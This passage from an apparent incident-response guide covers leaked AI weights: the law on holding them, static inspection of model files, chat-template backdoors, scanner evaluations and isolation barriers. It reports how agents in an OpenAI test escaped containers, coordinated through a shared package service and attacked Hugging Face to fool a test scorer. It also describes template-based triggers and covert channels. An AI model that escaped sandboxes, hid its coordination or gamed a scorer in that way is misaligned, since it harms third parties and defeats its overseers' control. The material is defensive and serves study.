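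The same arrangement could extend to the weights. The developer would run the model on an isolated machine, outside investigators would choose the tests, and both would keep hashed records of the results. For a model this dangerous, it is better to lock the weights first and arrange access later, provided that the developer also keeps the harness, settings and decryption keys. OpenAI has kept this possible by allowing models to return to restricted use on a case-by-case basis. Deleting the weights would have made later access impossible. For the responders' nine-billion-parameter model, encrypted storage with a short access list is enough.

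### The law on holding leaked weights

Most of the law that applies to leaked weights was written for other purposes, and the best-known leaks never led to a court ruling. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta sent copyright takedown notices but didn't sue ordinary downloaders. In January 2024 a compressed GGUF copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it, and suggested only that the uploader credit the company. Criminal courts have heard cases about other AI secrets, and in January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers.

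Trade secrets are the most serious concern. In both the United States and the European Union, a person can be liable for acquiring a secret if they knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained it improperly. Responders who suspect that a model is stolen meet that condition. The American criminal offence also covers possession, but it requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, which an honest investigator lacks. Another American rule protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected crime, but it doesn't clearly protect someone who runs the model for research. It is also unsettled at what point weights downloaded by thousands of people stop being secret.

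**Copyright** is less certain still. American law protects only works with a human author, and it is unclear whether weights qualify when people design the training but an automated process produces the numbers. Weights might also contain copies of other people's work. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures. The same month, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. Copying weights could therefore carry different legal risks in England and Germany.

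**Computer-misuse law** punishes unauthorised access, so receiving a file is seldom an offence, but what investigators do next can be. If the responders try a password from a transcript to see whether it still works, they are accessing someone else's computer without permission. They should give the password to the owner to test. They also have no automatic right to log in to the rented server, even though the attack on their client came from it. The hosting company can cooperate, but American law limits what the company may disclose of a customer's stored communications, so the police may have to make the request.

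A person who merely comes across stolen weights generally has no **duty to report** them, and most such duties fall on others. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it counts the theft of weights as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. The transcripts are more likely to trigger a deadline. If they show that the intruder took personal data from a European company, that company normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify its regulator.

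If the responders suspect that the GGUF file is stolen, they can have a lawyer send the file's hash to the likely owner, which reveals nothing about the contents. A match would settle the question. If the hashes differ, the file may still be stolen, because the thief may have compressed the model, and the owner would need to examine the file itself.

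## Inspecting model files before loading them

The responders have a sealed master copy of the disk and a working copy of the 5.4 GB model file. Before anyone loads the model, the responders examine the file without running any part of it, as malware analysts do with a suspicious program. The security company HiddenLayer used only this kind of static inspection to study the artifacts it recovered from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

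An analyst has to work through an ordinary program's instructions to learn what it does. A model file should be almost entirely numbers, so the responders only need to find any part that can run and any part that the format doesn't account for. How hard this is depends on the format.

### Pickle files

Pickle is the most dangerous common format, because loading a pickle file means carrying out its instructions. To rebuild a block of weights, the instructions in a normal file import a PyTorch function that builds tensors and call it with the necessary arguments. A malicious file uses the same steps to import and call a function that runs shell commands. The command runs as soon as Python reaches that call, and the rest of the model may then load normally.

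An analyst can print a pickle file's instructions without executing them, using a tool that comes with Python, but the printout can be very long. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the loading of about a thousand pickle models, and the average trace had 2,995 steps, of which 404 were relevant to security.

Harmless files also use functions that look dangerous. Many image-recognition models in the YOLO family call a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, and attackers use the same function. Hugging Face's scanner had marked 21 files in one of the samples "unsafe", most of them YOLO models, but Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found no attack.

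Pickle is still common. Of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle models. Kellas and colleagues' March 2025 figure was much higher, at 44.9%, but it included older repositories, so the two figures can't be used to measure how quickly pickle is disappearing.

### Python code beside the weights

A repository's own Python files can be just as dangerous. The fake Llama model that JFrog analysed used them and two other methods of attack. According to ThreatRoundup, two pickle files contained the same credential-stealing code as the Python files, and the chat template was designed to break out of the software that processes templates.

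Default settings would have stopped both. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has refused to load such pickles unless the user turns the protection off. Hugging Face's transformers library processes templates in a sandbox, although some inference servers don't. The Python files would still have run for anyone who set `trust_remote_code=True`, which allows a repository's own code to run.

Five hours later, the same account published another model, this time with no weights. There was no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The program that stole passwords and keys sent them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so a company monitoring its network would have seen a connection to a site its servers use every day. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day.

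Python files are usually the easiest part of an upload to inspect because they are plain text. The responders have none, but an investigator who receives a whole repository should start with the Python files and the configuration file that refers to them.

### Safetensors and GGUF

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header is a text list of the tensors that gives each one's name, number type and shape, and where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file contains only numbers.

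A GGUF file starts with a short header that gives the number of metadata entries and tensors. The metadata table follows, then a table listing each tensor's name, shape, data type and starting position. The weights come last, after some padding.

The tensor table gives each tensor's shape and number type, from which a reader can calculate its length, which the table omits. In Q4_K, a common compressed type, every 256 weights take up 144 bytes. A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains 65,536 such groups, so it occupies 9,437,184 bytes.

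The responders can use the same arithmetic to work out where their file should end. The weights begin at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest tensor ends 5,400,000,000 bytes after that, so the file should end at byte 5,406,000,000.

| Quantity | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Start of the weights | 6,000,000 |
| Distance from there to the end of the farthest tensor | 5,400,000,000 |
| Expected length of the file | 5,406,000,000 |
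| Actual length of the file | 5,418,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 12,000,000 |

GGUF pads its data to a fixed boundary, usually a multiple of 32 bytes, so padding could explain a few dozen extra bytes at the end of the file, but not 12 million.

llama.cpp would load this file without a warning, but a safetensors file with 12 MB left over would not load at all. As Düzgün explains, the safetensors loader refuses any file that its listed tensors don't fill exactly.

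The responders should copy the extra bytes into a separate file and treat that file as possible malware, even if it looks like random noise, because a compressed program looks like that too. The calculation covers only the end of the model file, so they also need to check elsewhere, including metadata entries that no runtime uses and the gaps between tensors. Düzgün identifies four places where a GGUF file can hide data, two of which have so far appeared only in laboratory tests.

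### Chat templates

The chat template is the only part of a normal GGUF file that runs. It is written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and the runtime executes it before every reply. Runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, use a restricted engine that gives the template no access to the operating system. Before a 2024 fix, a Python package built on llama.cpp lacked this restriction, so a malicious template could run any code on the machine.

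A restricted template can still change the model's input. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to ordinary templates without changing the weights. If the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the new lines placed a hidden instruction ahead of the rest of the conversation.

They tested 18 models with and without the altered template, and with and without the phrase, using 500 factual questions for each combination. The models averaged about 90% accuracy with the normal template. Accuracy fell to 15% when the altered template and the phrase were used together, because the phrase triggered an instruction to give plausible wrong answers. Neither had much effect alone. The errors were hard to notice. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to go into medicine, when the plan was the priesthood.

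The same method worked on agents. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase as usual. On a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 19% to 69% of triggered runs, depending on the model. Defences against prompt injection did little, because they filter text from outside, and the template adds its instruction as though the operator had written it. One defence cut the success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every ordinary task.

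Without the phrase, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the responders could question the model for weeks and never see the backdoor. They might find it in a few minutes by reading the template. The best check is to compare it line by line with the original developer's version. Searching for suspicious conditions is less reliable, because some legitimate templates also search messages, for example to remove the model's earlier reasoning. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in about 180,000 GGUF repositories, so the responders have a good chance of finding the template from which theirs was altered.

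### The Malspark scan

By November 2026 attackers were using altered templates. Düzgün, who publishes on the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Fewer people may have been affected, since one person can download a file several times.

Three of the five were identical models from the account timdedid. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the words "What is" in a user's message made the template insert a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

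The other two came from an account called Mir2k, which created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected companies to release. The remaining two contained models without safeguards, each with a Windows program attached after the last tensor. Their templates were harmless until November 26, when the account replaced them with versions that made the model begin every reply with a command. If the user pasted the command into a terminal, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets and record from the webcam.

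Anyone who inspected only the template before November 26 would have found nothing wrong, although the length check would already have revealed the extra bytes. A clean result therefore applies only to the exact file inspected, identified by its hash, because the repository's owner can change its contents the next day.

Removing the repositories didn't remove every copy either. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29. That day, Ollama, another model-sharing service, still offered a file with the same hash as one of the malicious files, and the file's page showed 173 downloads.

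The scan found five malicious models among more than three million repositories, a very low rate, but it could find only the kinds of tampering it was designed to detect. The rate also may not apply to a file from an intruder's server, which is not a random sample of those repositories.

The responders have a more specific reason to be interested in Mir2k, because one of its two models also had nine billion parameters. The attached program was 11.47 MB and was followed by about half a megabyte of filler, for a total close to the 12 MB they can't explain. They should compare the hash of their model file with the published one. If it differs, they can extract the program from the extra bytes, leaving out the filler, and compare the program's own hash. A match would suggest that the intruder had downloaded a booby-trapped model and was one of Mir2k's intended victims.

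### Flaws in the loaders

A malformed model file can exploit a bug in the program that reads it, even if the file's format doesn't store executable code. For example, a bug in llama.cpp (CVE-2025-49847) allowed the vocabulary in a GGUF file to overflow a memory buffer, a type of error that sometimes lets an attacker run code. Developers fixed the bug in June 2025.

Protective features can have bugs too. OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a bug in the PyTorch setting that blocks dangerous pickles. Even with the setting on, a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the bug. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a simpler failure in the image library timm, which didn't properly validate the saved models it opened. A malicious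 file could run code with the permissions of the program that loaded it. timm 1.0.26 fixed this.

Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, describes Zafran Security's research on flaws in the custom-code check in diffusers, a library for image-generation models with about seven million downloads a month. The library checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in another. An attacker could bypass the check by using a file it overlooked or by changing the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the steps. One variant avoided the check when the user loaded a model from a local copy, which is how investigators normally work. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on May 1, 2026, by moving the check to the point where the code loads.

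Updating the loader protects the responders from all of these bugs, but not from unreported ones, so loading the GGUF file stays at level 2.

### How well scanners and restricted loaders work

A scanner reads a pickle file and reports anything suspicious. A restricted loader opens the file but allows only functions on an approved list. Three studies have measured how well these tools work.

Kellas and colleagues tested them on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless ones, about a third of which came from the earlier collection. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) inserted attacks into 1,000 real models in three ways and compared the resulting 3,000 files with 3,000 harmless ones. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of malicious files the tool missed, and the second is the share of harmless files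 it flagged or blocked.

| Tool | How it decides | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Flags functions on a list of dangerous ones | 10.7%, 6.3% | 8.4%, 4.9% | 100%, 0% |
| PickleScan | Uses lists of dangerous and safe functions | Not tested | 0%, 28.7% | 100%, 0% |
| Fickling | Flags nearly everything not on a short safe list | Not tested | 1.2%, 99.5% | 0%, 94.5% |
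| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 47.6%, 0% | Not tested | 10.6%, 0% |
| PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader with one fixed list | 0%, 37.7% | Not tested | 32.0%, 1.8% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader with a list for each library | 0%, 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Traces the loading steps and judges their purpose | Not tested | 0%, 0.7% | Not tested |

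The figures from Qin and colleagues exclude files that a tool couldn't read. This makes ModelScan look better than it is, because it failed to read about a fifth of the files.

A scanner's record on known attacks is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. PickleScan, a version of which Hugging Face uses, caught every malicious file it could read in one test and none in another. Scanners that rely on a list of dangerous functions miss any function not on the list. Scanners also fail when they look for the pickle in a different part of the file than the loader does. Qin and colleagues compared three scanners with DITTO, and none of the three could read any of seven example files built to exploit this difference. A scanner may also misjudge an instruction whose effect depends on an earlier one.

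The attacks in *ShadowPickle* use code outside the model file, and a scanner may never examine that code. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked all 2,000 files made with two of the three methods, but only 39 of the 1,000 made with the third, which replaces a component that the loader trusts. The third method works only if the victim has first installed a tampered package, so it is less alarming than the 32% in the table suggests. Responders can avoid it by not installing anything listed in an artifact's instructions.

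DITTO had the best results of the scanners. It lets the normal loading software find the pickle, records the risky steps without carrying them out, and gives the relevant part of the record to a language model to judge. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model, since it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with one alternative and made no mistakes with another. An attacker could also write text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still recognised the attack in the one such test that Qin and colleagues report, but a single test is weak evidence that it would resist others.

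PickleBall takes more preparation. It analyses the source code of the library that produced a model, works out which functions a legitimate model of that type needs, and blocks the rest. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's restricted loader. Investigators can use PickleBall only if they know which library produced the model and can get its source code. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might be able to build something harmful from the permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack.

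For an investigator, a restricted loader is a better default than a scanner. If the loader wrongly blocks a harmless model, someone has to spend an hour finding out why, but a malicious model that a scanner wrongly passes can compromise the investigator's machine. A scanner can still help explain what the loader blocked.

None of these tools would have helped with the responders' GGUF file, which contains no pickle. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners also raised no alert on the Mir2k files, according to ThreatRoundup.

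### Converting or rebuilding a file

Investigators can copy only the numbers from a model file into a new file instead of trying to prove the original harmless. For a pickle model, this usually means converting it to safetensors. Conversion requires loading the pickle, so investigators should do it on a disposable machine, preferably with a restricted loader. They should then return the old file to evidence storage. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often leave the pickle beside the converted model, where a person or program may still load it.

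Düzgün's free tool for GGUF files, gguf-radar, checks the template and looks for hidden bytes without running anything, then builds a new file with the same weights. So far the evidence that it works comes from its author, but the responders can check the result themselves by hashing each tensor in the old and new files. Each pair of hashes should match, and the new file should be about 12 MB smaller. The responders can also start llama.cpp with the original developer's template, so that it ignores the one in the file.

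The rebuilt copy is safer to run, but it can't replace the original as evidence, because its hash is different and it may lack the template the intruder was using. If that template contains hidden instructions, the responders will need it to reproduce what the model did on the server.

### Data hidden in the weights themselves

Rebuilding a file preserves its weights, which can also contain hidden data. Düzgün traces the idea of hiding malware in a model file to *EvilModel* (2021), which wrote programs into the low bits of the weights, the binary equivalent of the last decimal places. Changing the lowest eight bits of a weight stored as a standard 32-bit number alters its value by at most about 0.003%, too little to have much effect on the model's answers. At one bit per weight, a model with nine billion weights can hold about 1.1 GB of hidden data.

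A program hidden this way can't start itself, because the runtime only calculates with the weights. Another program has to extract the bits, reassemble them in the right order and run the result. Investigators should look for that second program, which could be in a pickle, a Python file or a command that the model persuades someone to paste.

Quantising a model, which compresses it by rounding its weights, destroys most data hidden in the low bits. If the compressed format stores a group of weights in steps of 0.01, weights of 0.0712 and 0.0713 both round to seven steps, and the difference that encoded a hidden bit disappears. The responders' file is already quantised to 4.8 bits per weight, so any data hidden in the original 16-bit weights is very unlikely to have survived.

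Someone could still have hidden data in the weights after they were compressed, though this would be harder to do without damaging the model, because changing even the lowest bit of a compressed weight moves it by a whole quantisation step. Re-quantising to a different number of bits would also scramble most of this data, but re-quantising to the same format might not, because many weights would round back to their existing values. Either process can change how the model behaves, so the responders should re-quantise only a separate copy, and only if they have reason to suspect hidden data.

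### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and nothing loads the model until step 9.

1. Make a fresh copy on a disposable machine with no network connection, and check its hash against the manifest.
2. From another computer, search for the hash in public model libraries and malware databases. Don't upload the file, because some databases share uploads with their subscribers.
3. Identify the format from the file's first bytes, since anyone can change the extension. A GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF".
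4. List everything that came with the model, including adapters, and read the configuration and any Python files as text.
5. If there is a pickle, print its instructions and scan it. Treat an alert as a reason to read further and a clean scan as weak evidence.
6. In a safetensors or GGUF file, account for every byte, and check that the names and shapes of the tensors fit the type of model that the configuration describes.
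7. Extract the chat template as text and compare it with the original developer's version.
8. Give any unexplained bytes to a malware analyst as a separate file.
9. Rebuild a GGUF file, or convert a pickle with a restricted loader, and compare the tensors in the old and new files.
10. Update the loader that will run the model, and record the version of every tool along with its results.

Even if all ten checks pass, an unknown bug in llama.cpp could still let the file run code. Unless the hash matched a published model, the responders also won't know who made the weights or how capable the model is. A backdoor learned in training would pass every check, because it consists of ordinary weights in a valid file.

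## Building an isolated place to run the model

The responders have rebuilt the GGUF file without its 12 MB of unexplained bytes, and now they want to see what the model does. A malware analyst would use a disposable virtual machine. Whether that is safe enough for an AI model depends on how capable the model is, which tools it has, and what the virtual machine shares with the host computer.

### Five barriers and what each one shares

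A container is an ordinary program with a restricted view of the computer. It has its own files and list of running programs, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs can make several hundred kinds of request to the kernel, and a bug in how it handles any of them may let a program escape the container. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a Linux specialist advises against running anything untrusted on a shared kernel because researchers now report such bugs so often.

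Google's gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This smaller kernel handles most of the container's requests itself, so a program inside can reach much less of the host's code. A lightweight virtual machine, such as one run with Amazon's Firecracker, has a complete kernel of its own. An attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a flaw in the software that simulates the machine to reach the host.

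A dedicated machine shares no processor or memory with other work. An air-gapped room also has no network connection, so data gets in and out mainly through people and removable media.

| Barrier | What it still shares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel and hardware | Almost none |
| Container with a filtered kernel | A small part of the host's kernel, and the hardware | Slower file and network access, and some programs won't run |
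| Lightweight virtual machine | The simulation software and the hardware | Some memory and a short delay at the start, with little or no support for graphics processors |
| Dedicated machine | The network and any attached storage | A second computer, and time to wipe it between runs |
| Air-gapped room | People and removable media | Someone has to carry in every update and carry out every result |

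This ranking assumes that each barrier is set up properly. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents got out of misconfigured containers but never out of hardened ones, with or without gVisor. The security company Escape sponsored the article, and a different agent with more time might have done better.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports a much worse result for a barrier that should have been stronger. Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine and read a file on the host.

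The first attempt used a flaw in the host's kernel that had become public a few weeks earlier. It crashed the host after about an hour, and Dinaburg counts it as an escape because it would have succeeded with a little more work. After Dinaburg updated the kernel, the agent got out through the software that gives the virtual machine its network connection. Dinaburg then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source code, with only the features it needed. This time the agent worked for about 12 hours and combined three previously unknown flaws with one that the host's version of Linux had not yet fixed.

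The conditions favoured the agent. It started outside the virtual machine, so it may have learned more about the host than a confined agent could, and the host ran an old Linux release with some processor protections turned off. But the updates available at the time would not have fixed all the vulnerabilities used in the third escape. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Dinaburg's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine exposes too much code, and that even a display adds more. Firecracker simulates far fewer devices. According to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), it provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained.

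The responders' nine-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to match GPT-5.6-Cyber, so an updated virtual machine with no display, sound or shared folders is a reasonable inner barrier. Level 3 also requires separate hardware, so a model that did escape the virtual machine would only reach a computer with nothing else on it.

Separate hardware also closes channels that software barriers can miss. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes a test in which agents in separate lightweight virtual machines had no network link or shared file but exchanged data through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One program can slow another's memory access by filling the cache, and the second can read the pattern of delays as ones and zeros. The testers had asked the agents to find a way around the isolation. The method requires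 both programs to run on the same physical machine, so it doesn't work for an agent that has a computer to itself.

### The graphics processor problem

Running a large model usually requires a graphics processor (GPU), which malware laboratories rarely need. The model has to read all of its weights to produce each piece of text, and a GPU can read memory ten or more times as fast as an ordinary processor.

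Adding a GPU weakens several barriers. A program in a container can use the GPU only through the manufacturer's driver, a large piece of software that runs partly in the host's kernel. gVisor has to pass the program's GPU requests on to this driver, so it offers less protection than usual.

The software that connects containers to GPUs can also have flaws. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed one in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which containers commonly use to reach NVIDIA GPUs. It let a malicious container image (the package of files from which a container starts) take full control of the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. Before the fix, investigators would have been at risk if they started an image found on an intruder's server, but not if they built their own.

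A virtual machine can have exclusive use of a GPU, which keeps the driver and its bugs inside the virtual machine. The GPU can still read and write the computer's main memory directly, so the host has to restrict that access with a hardware feature called an IOMMU.

GPUs can also retain data from earlier work. In January 2024, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* showed that on some Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination chips, one program could read data that another had left in part of the GPU's memory. On one AMD card, the leak was large enough to reconstruct a language model's replies. Trail of Bits did not find the problem on NVIDIA cards. Investigators can avoid this risk by giving each investigation its own card and switching the machine off completely between runs.

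Newer attacks corrupt GPU memory as well as read it. *GPUHammer*, a 2025 study from the University of Toronto, flipped single bits on an NVIDIA card by rapidly accessing neighbouring memory. One flipped bit cut an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. *GPUBreach*, the 2026 study that copied weights from running models, combined bit flips with bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the host, even with an IOMMU in place.

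These attacks require running code on the GPU, which weights alone cannot do. An agent with a command line could do so if its commands ran on the machine with the GPU. Investigators should therefore run the model on one machine and its tools on another that has no GPU, with a link between them that carries only text.

The responders can run their model without a GPU, because at 5.4 GB it fits in an ordinary computer's memory. A desktop that reads 80 GB a second from memory could produce at most about 15 tokens a second, compared with about 185 on a GPU that reads 1,000 GB a second. Even the slower rate is faster than most people read.

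### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The best-documented containment failure involving AI agents took place at OpenAI between May and July 2026. The main agents involved were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities.

Each agent worked in a container with no direct internet access. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could fetch packages from the internet. Many agents used the same password to reach Artifactory, and they could also write to it. METR notes that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

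The trouble began in training runs, before the July tests. The table combines information from OpenAI's technical report and the company's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One agent left a note on the package service asking for a missing file, and others later began exchanging messages there | No recorded response |
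| May 26 | Agents used the service to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator rights over the service | After an alert about network scanning, staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy use by agents knocked the service offline | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, removed the shared password, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
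| July 8–9 | Agents set up a new message board, using folder names as messages, and reached the internet again | No recorded response |
| July 10–13 | Agents found leaked Hugging Face credentials and broke into the company's systems | OpenAI did not know |
| July 19–21 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack and announce the link publicly |

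METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between July 8 and July 13, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one compromised server process to administrator access across several clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

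Two models took part. The research model that OpenAI later locked away did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was about the same size and was running with fewer safeguards than the version customers use. Some GPT-5.6 agents reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private data.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Participation in the message board also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. An agent that cannot finish its task and has no limit on its effort has more reason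 and more time to look for ways to escape, so investigators should set a limit before each run.

Preventing this would have taken more than better containers. On July 9 two agents broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine. One then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, but it got around them through the package service. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls this a classic failure of isolation, because every agent could reach a shared component that had network access. That is a fair criticism of the design, although the agents also needed several previously unknown flaws to exploit it.

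OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the activity earlier. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on warning signs weeks before the breach. The late-May observation did not show the people leading the July 5 response why the message board mattered. On June 27 the investigators identified the message board but let the test continue. The July rebuild repaired a damaged service but did not address the agents' search for ways through it, and they were back on the internet within a day of the tests resuming.

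Hugging Face recognised an attack before OpenAI did. It had already cut off the agents when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

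### What OpenAI changed

On July 20 OpenAI began requiring lightweight virtual machines for all work in that research environment and blocked the work's outbound network access. It later removed the package service from the environment. It also added two layers of network control, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so that breaking one would not open the other. High-risk work can now reach only a store of saved internet content, and only when a task needs it.

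OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind of escape.

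The changes delayed training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company was also cautious because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach its highest threshold for cyberattack ability.

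By October OpenAI had moved training and evaluation into offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes as one layer alongside alignment and monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) concludes from it that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

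Few investigators could build anything like this, but most don't need to. OpenAI has to run huge numbers of agents at once and supply them with software, whereas the responders have one small model and can install everything it needs before they start.

### How well air gaps work

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but a chain of connected machines still led outside. A true air gap would have removed that chain. The best evidence on how attackers cross air gaps comes from espionage.

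In *Jumping the air gap* (2021), the security company ESET examined the 17 publicly known sets of malware designed to cross air gaps, spanning about 15 years. All 17 used USB drives, and more than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut or autorun files, which can start a program when someone plugs in the drive or views its contents. In 2024 ESET described two more toolsets that travelled on USB drives, which a group called GoldenJackal had used against government organisations.

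Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has shown that data can also leave an isolated computer through fan noise, blinking drive lights and the faint radio waves that memory chips emit. Guri's *RAMBO* (2024) used the radio waves to send up to 1,000 bits a second over several metres. ESET found no confirmed or suspected use of such channels in its 17 cases, though successful use would be hard to detect.

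At *RAMBO*'s top speed, the responders' 5.4 GB model would take 500 days to leak, but a 20-character password would take less than a fifth of a second. These channels are therefore a greater threat to the transcripts than to the weights. An attacker would also need hostile software on the isolated machine and a receiver nearby. The responders should leave phones and other wireless devices outside the room, which costs nothing, but a shielded room would be a waste of money for this model. The precaution matters more at level 4, because OpenAI's cache test showed that capable agents can find hardware channels when asked to.

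### Moving tools in and results out

USB drives deserve far more attention than radio waves, because investigators have to bring in software and take out results, and each transfer briefly bridges the air gap.

The safest cheap option for inbound files is a write-once disc. Someone downloads the tools on a clean computer, checks their hashes and signatures, burns the disc and carries it into the room, where it stays. The isolated machine cannot add anything to a finished disc, so hostile software on that machine can't use the disc to get out.

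A laboratory that often moves files can buy a data diode, a network device with a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other. Data can travel only towards the sensor. The sender never gets confirmation that a file arrived, so the software sends extra copies or error-correcting data. A diode that points inwards prevents leaks through that connection but will still let malware in. One that points outwards protects the laboratory from the network but would let a thief send out the weights.

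Moving results out of the room is harder, because they may be hostile. Investigators should write them as plain text to a fresh disc, with a size limit that suits the job. A 2 MB limit leaves ample room for a day's notes but not for a 5.4 GB model. A second person then opens the disc on an intermediate computer with no network connection, checks its contents and approves the transfer. This check will catch an unexpected program or a large encrypted file, but a few hidden characters in ordinary text could still get through.

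Two further rules come directly from the OpenAI incident. The first is to share no credentials. Every machine in the laboratory needs a password used nowhere else, and none should hold keys to an email account, a cloud service or the evidence store.

Investigators should also prevent runs from sharing caches, package servers, network folders, clipboards or any other place where one run can leave something for another to find. OpenAI's agents used a cache to leave messages for one another, and the keys they left in it later let other agents back in. A cache can look harmless because it is only meant to save time. Investigators should start each run from the same clean disk image and copy in the packages it needs, so there is no live server to contact.

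### The responders' laboratory

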